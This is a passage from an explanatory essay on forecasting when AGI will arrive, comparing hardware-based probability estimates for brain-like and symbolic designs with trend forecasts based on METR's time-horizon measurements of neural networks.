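| Hardware in FLOP/s | Chance it is enough for the brain-like design | Chance it is enough for the symbolic design |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.999 | 0.67 |

Raising hardware from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s takes the brain-like design from probably impossible to probably possible. For the symbolic design, this and every other hundredfold increase within the range adds only 17 percentage points to the probability that it is possible, so there is no particular amount of hardware at which to expect a symbolic AGI.

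If new evidence about the brain moved the median estimate to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chance that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough for the brain-like design would fall from 0.84 to 0.16. The chance for the symbolic design would stay at 0.5, unless the evidence also showed something about how symbolic programs work.

The symbolic column depends on limits I assumed. If the range extended to 10²⁸, the chances at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ would be 0.22 and 0.33. I also assumed that some symbolic program can reach human level. Someone who gives this only a 60% chance would multiply every number in the column by 0.6.

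AGI requires the right program as well as enough hardware. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone knows how to write a symbolic AGI program by the relevant date, whatever the hardware. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s then raises the chance of a symbolic AGI from about 7% to 10%. Faster computers might also help researchers find the program, so the increase could be larger.

The Fugaku supercomputer had a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. In this example, it had more than a 99% chance of being fast enough to run the brain-like design and a 63% chance for the symbolic one, but nobody had an AGI to run on it. On these assumptions, people almost certainly lacked either the program for a brain-like AGI or the compute to train it, so a better estimate of the compute needed to run one would have helped very little in predicting when it would arrive.

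### What forecasters use in 2026

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's method the best available way to make a best guess, but noted that it had little history. At the time, forecasters had few measurements of general ability from which to extrapolate. They now have several years of data on neural networks and rely mostly on that.

One widely used measure is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, models' time horizons had grown from seconds to hours and had nearly reached a day. The AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

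A forecast of this kind needs no estimate of the brain. If the horizon is one working day of 8 hours and doubles every five months, it will reach a working month of about 170 hours after 4.4 doublings, or 22 months. The forecaster still has to guess which horizon counts as AGI and whether the trend will last. METR also warned in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

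METR could give the same tasks to any design, including a symbolic system, and it already measures language models together with the tools they use. But the observed rate of improvement comes from neural networks, whose developers have been increasing effective compute about tenfold a year. A new design would start its own trend, and we couldn't infer its slope from the old one.

Forecasts based on these trends therefore rest on the unstated assumption that neural networks will reach AGI. Alexander finds that most people who give dates after the 2040s expect the present approach to fail. A forecast can account for both outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that neural networks have a 60% chance of reaching AGI by some date, and that if they don't, another design has a 10% chance of doing so by then. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. If neural networks then turn out to be a dead end, the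 chance drops to 10%.

The measured trends contribute nothing to that remaining 10%. A brain-based estimate contributes something if the replacement is another brain-like program, but much less if it is symbolic. The forecaster would have to rely mainly on how often researchers discover new methods and how long they take to develop them, and the records of both are poor. Yudkowsky advises people without inside knowledge of the field to plan for no more than two years' warning. The warning may be even shorter for a design that nobody is measuring yet.
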